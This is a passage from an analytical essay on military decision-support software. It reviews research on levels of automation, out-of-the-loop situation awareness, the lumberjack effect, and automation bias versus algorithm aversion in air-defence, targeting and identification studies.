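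Two experts in naval operations evaluated both interfaces in a scenario that rose from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither interface was better overall, and each had strengths in different situations. The team then combined the two and showed the result to two more experts. In the combined version, the software gathers and interprets detections at level 6, explains its labels and lets the operator open the unfiltered data. For decisions it drops to level 4, ranking possible actions and letting the operator substitute another. The software carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats clear of one another. Actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a confrontation need approval, and planners can lock that setting before the mission so that nobody switches it off at sea.

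The experts favoured different levels for different steps, and van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that mixed levels best fit operational, legal and technical realities. This conclusion is plausible and agrees with the calculation for the battery, but it is based on the opinions of four people, and one pair judged the uniform patterns while another judged the mixed one. The team acknowledges that it has not fully evaluated the claimed advantages.

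The design's approval countdown deserves more suspicion than the team gives it. As the team describes the switch between modes, a "human-approved" action goes ahead after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires, so an operator busy with another boat would approve an action by doing nothing. The team classes level 4 as having a human in the loop, but a machine that acts when the operator doesn't respond is usually defined as having a human on the loop. A navy that wanted to require explicit approval would have to remove the countdown as well as lock the setting.

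### Changing the level during an operation

The mixed pattern varies the level of automation by action, while adaptive automation varies it over time. Changing the level over time is appealing because the better setting can depend on conditions, as it did in the battery calculation, where it depended on how many of the tracks were hostile. Some writers call a system "adaptive" only if the machine changes the level, and "adaptable" if a person does. Ruscio and colleagues give an example from air traffic control in which either could make the change. In normal traffic, software suggests a delay for an arriving aircraft, and the controller approves it and instructs the crew. As traffic builds, the software's choice takes effect unless the controller vetoes it, and the software itself sends the arrival time to the aircraft.

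An event, such as five fast tracks appearing within ten seconds, can trigger a change in the level of automation. So can a sign that the operator is falling behind, such as a queue of unexamined tracks. Software can also try to infer the operator's condition from measurements such as heart rate or brain activity. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work under the name "operator functional state classification".

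Under the expected-loss rule, the battery would switch to the veto setting when more than one track in six is hostile, but it would count hostile tracks by its own labels. If it mislabeled a flight of returning jets as missiles, that error would also trigger the switch to the setting that fires on them. An enemy could cause the same switch with cheap decoys. A warning from a separate radar would be a safer trigger, because it would not share the error.

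Even a well-timed change can confuse the crew. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion as a drawback of their mixed pattern. In mode confusion, the operator misunderstands who is in control. After the switch, a battery commander who is used to holding fire by leaving the button alone would allow the launch by doing the same. The change back is also dangerous, because the commander may wait for a launch that the software will no longer make. Both errors are most likely in a raid, when nobody is reading status messages. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose displaying the current mode clearly. The designer could also require the commander to acknowledge each change, which would take a few of the 100 seconds.

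Another solution is to have people change the level of automation under conditions set beforehand. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last defence against missiles, can fire autonomously, but crews enable this mode only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend similar rules for software that only gives advice.

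### Criteria for planning and targeting software

Probasco and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want commanders to ask about scope, data and human-machine interaction before they rely on a decision support system. Scope covers which uses the software suits and whether conditions still resemble those in which its makers trained and tested it. Data covers whether the evidence behind an output can support it. Human-machine interaction covers how well the operator and the software perform together. Commanders should also be able to withdraw the system when conditions change.

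*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a later CSET study, examines where such software would be most useful. It looks for processes that take a lot of data, coordination and staff time, and especially for those that delay everything else. Its two worked examples are supplying ammunition to artillery and planning air strikes.

Ammunition supply is the simpler case. Planners forecast demand, collect stock reports from artillery units, write an order and arrange deliveries, mostly by voice, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending the Maven Smart System, software the US Army already uses for targeting, so that it always holds an up-to-date draft order for a commander to review and send. This is roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

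The task only partly meets the scope criterion. Routing trucks resembles a problem that parcel companies solve every day, but the demand for shells depends on what the enemy does, and Probasco and colleagues regard some of that uncertainty as impossible to remove. The task does worse on data, because stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If the unit under heaviest attack cannot transmit, software that treats its last report as current will send the shells elsewhere. The planner should therefore concentrate on checking units that have stopped reporting, and can telephone them if there are minutes to spare.

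Air strikes involve a longer process, and the right level of automation differs from stage to stage. The US military's joint air tasking cycle takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the missions. Staff compile a list of targets, match weapons to each target, allocate aircraft, crews and tankers, and write the orders. They keep much of the list in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Planners who work from an old copy may attack a target that has since been added to the no-strike list, so a single shared database could prevent some mistakes as well as save time.

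Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would automate the allocation of aircraft much more than the matching of weapons to targets, although doctrine puts both in the same stage. They would leave the matching to experienced people and have software only assemble the facts about available bombs, aircraft and crews. They would largely automate allocation, with staff reviewing the result, because it is a scheduling problem with proven algorithms. They estimate that allocation might then take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. CSET's earlier questions support this division, because allocation has a clear scope and draws mostly on data about a force's own aircraft, whereas the choice of weapon depends on judgments about the target and the people near it.

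The comparison with parcel delivery is limited because delivery vans do not come under fire. A larger worry is how headquarters will use the time saved. At present, planners close the target list 36 hours before the missions, and a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Software could reschedule quickly enough to add dozens of late targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may then underestimate the people and time needed for the remaining judgments. Rescheduling the tankers faster does not shorten the time someone needs to check, for each late target, whether civilians have moved into the building since analysts last looked at it.

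## How supervising a machine weakens situation awareness

Somebody usually still has to watch the software and step in when it fails, however much of the task it does. People who watch a machine tend to know less about the situation than people who do the work themselves, and they perform worse when they suddenly have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. This is a problem for designers who rely on the crew to catch a wrong label, because the label itself makes the crew less likely to notice the error.

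### From controller to onlooker

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases and little practice on the easy ones. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this with an expert system that helped people make navigation decisions. After the system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to a shift from actively working out what was happening to passively receiving information.

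In the air-defence battery, an operator who identifies a track from the raw display will remember some of the data afterwards, while one whose display already labels the track "missile" can move on without examining the data.

Supervisors also begin to check less, because checking rarely finds anything. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 study of eye movements during supervision, describes supervision as a job with very few interventions, each of them critical. In some military searches, threats are inherently rare. Operators who examine sonar data from the seabed may go through entire datasets without encountering a threat, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

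The supervising commander's knowledge then falls out of date. If the commander last looked closely at an aircraft's track 20 seconds ago, the aircraft has flown up to five kilometres since, and it may have slowed and turned towards the runway. The commander also takes longer to notice a wrong label, because that requires comparing the label with data the commander has stopped following.

Once somebody notices a problem, the battery's crew has to work out again what is happening before acting on it, and they have 100 seconds at most. By comparison, Bainbridge observed that people who ran industrial plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

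Weakened manual skills slow the crew further, but this is a separate problem from an outdated understanding of the situation. Manual practice maintains the crew's skills, but it can't help them know what a track has done in the past 20 seconds.

### Measuring what the supervisor has lost

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation, then compares the answers with what the simulator recorded. In the battery, the questions could cover all three levels of awareness: how many tracks were on the screen, which were probably friendly, and which would be within five kilometres in half a minute.

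Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used SAGAT to measure situation awareness in people steering a simulated coastal trading ship through the Baltic. Awareness was lower when an autopilot steered for them and lower when the workload was high, and the two losses added together. This counts against the idea that a machine frees the operator's attention for the wider scene, because the autopilot should then have reduced awareness less, or even improved it, when the workload was high.

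SAGAT also has limits. It tests what people can remember with the screens blank, but a good operator may remember little and know exactly where to look. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time the answers. Freezing a live exercise is also hard to arrange. Bodily signs can be measured without a freeze, but they are difficult to interpret. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports that people's eyelids opened less and their pupils shrank under high automation, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of slackening. Eyelids also opened less when alerts came through two channels instead of sound alone, but in that case the researchers judged awareness to be higher because people answered more accurately. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a review from November 2026, makes the general point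 that a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a state of mind.

A takeover test measures the consequence directly. The automation stops or makes a mistake, and the experimenter records whether the person does the task correctly and how long it takes. Announcing the failure changes what the test measures. If a message tells the crew that labelling has stopped, the test measures only how well they take over the work. If the software labels a jet as a missile and nothing alerts the crew, the result also includes the time they take to notice the mistake.

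### Thirty people and a range of levels

Endsley and Kaber tested their ten-level scale on 30 people in a simulated control task with several automation failures. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people benefited most when the machine carried out actions for them, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had no part in carrying out actions recovered worst.

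Automating the choice between options, by contrast, reduced workload and raised awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the machine generated options together than when either did it alone. So more automation did not steadily reduce awareness, and sharing a task was not always a safe compromise. For the battery, this suggests that operators who never launch by hand may struggle most when they have to.

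### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Single experiments like this one have few participants and often contradict each other. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve results when it works and worsen them when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate, but leave them worse off if it errs.

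Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by result. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, corrected for ties. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every step made it worse.

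Suppose an experiment compares three displays, and operators do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Two of the three pairs of displays then match the order of automation and the third is a tie, so tau is 0.82 after correcting for ties. The team averaged the tau values across the experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Separate results |
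|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | 5 negative, 4 zero or positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

These numbers measure how consistent the results were, not how large the losses were. An experiment with two conditions scores +1 or −1 for any significant difference, however small, and a real loss scores zero if the experiment was too small to detect it. The average of −.337 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third.

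The benefit is much better established than the costs. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests for the costs, which gave p = .031 for the return to manual work and p = .049 for awareness. The more usual two-sided test would roughly double both figures and put them above the conventional limit of .05. The awareness measure also combined experiments that used SAGAT or questionnaires with others in which the team counted people's failure to notice the machine's mistakes as evidence of low awareness. Those failures partly reflect automation bias, which has its own causes.

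Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse, and proposed that it worsens when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a return to manual work. Their explanation is that people who choose an action themselves retain the information behind the choice. They advise that people keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out if the ability to take over matters.

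The −.90 is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments behind it measured a return to manual work. The team also found the boundary by searching results it already had. Endsley and Kaber's experiment suggests a different place for it, since participants' awareness rose when the machine made the choice and their recovery suffered when it took over the action. The team's boundary is a reasonable hypothesis to design around, but it is not a measured threshold.

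In the battery, the threshold would fall between labelling a track and assigning an interceptor to it. Keeping automation below that threshold would not make the labels safe, because the hypothesis concerns how well the crew copes after the software fails, and a wrong label that nobody questions can kill a pilot before the crew responds to the failure.

### Targeting and submarine tasks

Some experiments come closer to military work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked and monitored by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In another the pilot released the weapon after the computer had found and identified the target. Pilots responded faster on the separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, although they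 had more to do. Taking part in the targeting may have kept them more alert in general, but the experiment does not show that they judged the targets any better.

Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) used a simulated command post, where participants matched the most dangerous enemy unit with a friendly unit that could engage it. Some had software that organised the information, and others had software that recommended matches. Correct support made them faster. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended matches than when it only organised information. That fits the proposed boundary, but participants had the bad advice in front of them as they decided, so the study did not test how well people take over after the advice stops.

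Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues separated these possibilities better in a series of submarine simulations. Participants tracked nearby vessels ("contacts"), classified each one, marked where it would pass closest and dived when necessary. An experiment published in 2020 compared software that gathered and analysed information with software that recommended decisions. The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload, and they did not harm awareness or the return to manual control any more than the information software did.

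The same group's *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared software that recommended classifications with software that made them. Recommendations lowered workload but hurt performance on the tasks that people still did by hand. Software that acted by itself did not hurt performance on those tasks. Late in the task, the software began to get classifications wrong. Compared with people who had no automation, users of the software that acted by itself showed no loss of awareness or skill when they returned to manual work, so the lumberjack effect was absent on those measures.

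Yet they were less likely to notice the failure than people who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation. They may have known where the contacts were but stopped checking how the software classified them. An operator can be aware of the contacts without being aware of what the software is doing, and so may do well on a SAGAT test about contacts but still miss the software's error. This makes an independent warning valuable for the battery, since a crew able to take over competently can help only if someone realises that it needs to.

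### Twelve seconds slower

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to control simulated air traffic and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half the students, software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software found the conflicts and moved one aircraft in each pair up by 1,000 feet. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts, without warning.

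Students whose software normally resolved the conflicts caught about as many of the ones it missed as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with them. A cruise missile at the speed assumed for the battery covers three kilometres in 12 seconds, so such a delay could use up an eighth of the crew's time. The figure does not transfer to a trained crew, but it shows how a delay can matter in air defence even when accuracy seems unaffected.

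The less automated version also had a drawback, because its users intervened more often against aircraft that were not in conflict. A battery crew making the equivalent error would fire on a friendly jet. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether performance drops further when a more automated system fails, but they measured neither routine conflict detection nor situation awareness. Their study therefore can't show whether more automation improved routine performance, or whether lost situation awareness explains the drop after a failure.

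They also asked the students every three minutes how busy, tired, trusting and engaged they felt. With either kind of software, students who felt busier than usual were less likely to resolve the next conflict the software missed. This complicates the usual explanation that supervisors fail because they have too little to do. Rising trust was linked to slower takeovers in the team's earlier experiment, but to more missed conflicts being resolved in this one. These results give little basis for an adaptive system that uses an operator's trust to decide when to hand back control.

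### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of this evidence comes from students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. Routine performance improved with automation in one of those four, worsened in one and did not change in two. The three of them that measured situation awareness found that automation had no effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model may hold for simple work but has little support in complex work.

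Those four experiments are weak evidence against it as well. Only one measured a return to manual work, one had six participants, and another had three in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning had better data, from simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in which eight licensed crews tested a system that relieves pressure in the plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness went up, while their workload and how well they handled the fault did not change.

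Two other studies at first seem to agree. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an experiment on a French simulator in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone and could ignore the software. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts examined 17 occasions when the operators had probably fallen out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

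Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, chiefly because a valve stuck while the software guiding the crews kept working. In the battery, this would be like a launcher jamming while every label on the screen was correct. Good software might well help a crew cope with that. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself fails, for example when the labels are wrong or disappear, and the experiment did not test that. The objection seems logically sound to me, although crews also have to deal with equipment faults.

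They also object to how the experiment measured awareness. Operators filled in a questionnaire about which of the plant's readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and SAGAT would have tested whether they knew the position. The operators also answered after each scenario, by which time they could have worked out what was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in other experiments. That shows it measures something, but not necessarily awareness at the moment of failure.

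The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and in handling failures. With eight crews, it could easily have missed a moderate loss in handling the fault. As the lumberjack model predicts, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Licensed operators are well placed to notice when they are losing track of a plant, though their ratings can be wrong.

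In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their data support the narrower conclusion that trained crews can use software that guides them through procedures without handling a plant fault noticeably worse. The laboratory experiments show that taking people out of a task can make them recover less well when the automation fails, but they don't show how large this harm would be for a trained crew. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that it is an open question how far the effect extends to complex work.

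A battery's designer could test the effect of labels directly. Trained crews would fight several simulated raids with either the labelled or the raw display, and in the last raid the software would label one returning friendly jet as hostile. Each crew could face only one such error, because people who have caught one mistake start looking for the next. If 20% of crews with the raw display and 40% of those with labels shot down the jet, the test would need about 80 crews for each display to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few armed forces could spare 160 crews, which helps to explain why researchers so often use students and make the software fail repeatedly.

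## When people follow or reject the machine's advice

Even a crew that has kept up with a raid must decide whether to trust its software. Suppose the battery's display labels a track a missile, but the speed shown beside the label is falling and the track is turning towards the runway. A commander who fires anyway shows automation bias, following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists call this a commission error. Automation bias also produces omission errors, as when the commander overlooks a real missile on the screen because the software did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control the system.

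The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting good advice because it comes from a machine. A commander who saw the software mislabel a jet last week may ignore it today when it correctly identifies a missile, and the missile could hit the base.

A bad outcome does not prove that either error occurred. If an object's speed, height and course all fit a missile, a commander who trusts a wrong label is unlucky rather than biased. Most experiments record only whether the advice was right and whether people followed it, so their results need careful reading.

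People over-rely on machines partly to save mental effort. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe another motive, "moral buffering". An officer who defers to software can share the guilt for a wrongful death with the software and whoever decided to buy it.

Telling officers to be more suspicious reduces automation bias but increases aversion. The better aim is for people to follow the machine where it is likely to be right and check or overrule it where it is not. This is hard because a machine's reliability depends on where a force uses it.

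### How many wrong flags get through

Suppose software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets and 1% of the other objects. A reviewer then rejects 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Real targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 95 | 99 |
| Approved by the reviewer | about 86 | about 40 |

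The software classifies 99% of the objects correctly, yet slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, because other objects outnumber real targets 99 to 1. The reviewer removes most of the wrong flags but still approves about 40, nearly a third of everything approved. To reduce that to ten, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of the wrong flags.

If the force uses the same software in an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, the software produces 950 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 91% of its flags are now right. The same reviewer, with the same habits, would remove 54 wrong flags and discard 95 real targets. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as it did for the battery's launch settings, but a reviewer who did not know that the proportion of targets had changed would not know to reconsider it.

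A reviewer needs evidence that separates correct flags from wrong ones, and time to look at it. Approving flags at the software's average rate of accuracy is not enough either. In the original area, 49% of flags are correct, and a reviewer who approved 49% of them at random would pass about 48 wrong flags and 47 correct ones.

### Nine countries

The largest experiment on military advice of this kind, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden.

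A supposed teammate then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was right. Participants received no advice in about one round in nine.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with the person's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25% for those with more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They infer that novices lean towards aversion, people with some knowledge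 towards automation bias, and experts towards neither.

The curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how willing people were to take a machine's advice, which is not the same as automation bias. Its upper end is also based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among participants who had done badly during practice. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was right about half the time if they had little AI background and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot.

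### West Point cadets and the public

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

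Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for young members of the public. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, but whether the adviser was described as a human or an algorithm made little difference. The young members of the public barely responded to either description.

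Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their model provides little support for the role of AI exposure, since a person's AI background did not predict these errors once the model controlled for the person's group. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar.

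Skill at the task may explain part of the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their guess to the advice of a well-tested system, so switching may have been sensible even when the advice was wrong. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

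Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, and conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. Their figures do not support this conclusion. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it must include those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If that answer was right and the participant kept it, the analysis apparently counts this as rejecting the AI's advice. Otherwise the public would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The experiment is decent evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it does not show how much aversion there was.

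### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The aircraft identification survey involved no deaths, even hypothetical ones. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a task closer to the decisions that worry critics. They recreated the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and had 2,015 Israeli military personnel judge proposed strikes in two experiments. In an earlier project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because nobody can hold software to account.

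Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

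This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a computer made it, but weaker evidence that they do not trust computers too much. Suppose personnel approved 80% of the strikes that an officer proposed and 70% of identical strikes that software proposed. They would clearly prefer the officer, but if half of the proposed strikes should have been rejected, they would be approving far too many in both cases. The preference is also not necessarily a harmful aversion to software, since that depends on whether the software's intelligence was as good as the officer's.

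The experiments also tested explanations. When personnel received more detailed information with each recommendation, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations.

Closing the gap would be an improvement if the details helped people recognise sound recommendations, but dangerous if they made any recommendation more persuasive, including a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A targeting cell needs to know whether officers who see an explanation reject more of the wrong targets, and equal approval rates for human and machine sources do not show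 that.

Press reports from Gaza described officers approving targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether personnel are more careful when they know researchers are studying them. They may well be, but the reports and the experiment are compatible even without this effect, because an officer who mistrusts software in an unhurried test may still approve its targets when commanders demand speed.

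### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy decide whether to shoot. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in the role of gunner, operating a remotely controlled weapon to protect a patrol. In one series a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had text labels like those of a commercial image-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong.

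In the first round, 54 cadets made the right decision in 77.6% of clips, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, and the labels still had no significant effect. In the blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2% correct) than with right ones (69.4%), probably by chance.

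The object the person held mattered far more. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets took it for a weapon. When the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held the camera. This means about two in three cadets would have shot the person with the camera. Cadets usually felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong.

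A correct label could save a life in this situation. The published models estimate the average effect of labels across all the clips in a series, so they do not measure whether a correct label helped with the camera in particular.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, use the same experiments to make a broader point, that soldiers may not pay attention to such software. Optimists who expect it to prevent mistakes and pessimists who expect it to dull soldiers' moral judgment both assume that soldiers will.

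That is a useful warning, but 81 people are too few to show that labels have no effect. In one comparison for the blurred footage, the modelled share of correct decisions was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The cadets' own accounts also suggest some influence. After seeing wrong labels in the blurred clips, 45% said the labels had made their decisions worse, compared with 34% in the clear clips.

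### Why the results differ

The four studies variously found that people favoured the machine's advice, resisted it, or ignored it. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Comparison behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Own or enemy aircraft | People with more or less AI background |
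| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public | The same | Cadets or public, when the AI was wrong |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | Intelligence from software or from people |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Whether to shoot | Right, wrong or no labels |

People's confidence in their own judgment is a recurring factor in the results. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The Australian cadets relied on what they saw and ignored the labels. These findings offer little reassurance about software that ranks people by their phone records, because the reviewer has no direct observations on which to base a disagreement.

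Time and difficulty probably matter too. Some of the Australian cadets complained that the clips were slow and lacked urgency, and the researchers think the spare time may have reduced reliance on the labels. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied the time allowed but also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to haste alone.

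The effect of higher stakes on people depends on what the machine recommends. In the Israeli experiments the software proposed killing, so an officer who hesitated left things as they were, and a greater risk to civilians is a good reason to hesitate. In the air-defence battery, hesitation can let a missile hit the barracks, so a commander who mistrusts software as much as the Israeli officers did might still press the button. Results about approving strikes therefore do not transfer easily to defending against them.

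The most important difference from war is that about half of the advice in the aircraft surveys and the Australian clips was wrong. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is worthless, so people should ignore it. Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, which was sensible in that experiment but would be unwise with software that is right 99 times in 100.

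No armed force would knowingly field software as bad as that, so crews will work with systems that are right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments in which the software is often wrong may therefore make soldiers look more vigilant than they would be in service.

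None of the four experiments reproduces months of correct advice followed by a rare mistake. None has a tired reviewer working through a long queue of flags, few of them real targets, while a superior asks why approvals are slow. No enemy tries to fool the software in these experiments, and participants know that nobody will die. The aircraft surveys could not detect omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

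These studies also test individuals, but headquarters sets the rules for approving targets. If a procedure tells staff to accept every flag above a certain score, an officer who approves 40 wrong ones may be following orders rather than showing automation bias. An essay from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement are a more likely cause of excessive civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias.

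### Options that never reach the screen

In all these experiments, researchers fixed the options in advance: friend or enemy, strike or no strike, shoot or hold. Real software also affects which options a commander sees. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this is a separate danger. Talbert describes a targeting screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft run short of fuel. The software has already filtered out other possible targets and other readings of the evidence. A commander with automation bias gives the software's recommendation too much weight against visible alternatives, but in this case the commander sees no alternatives.

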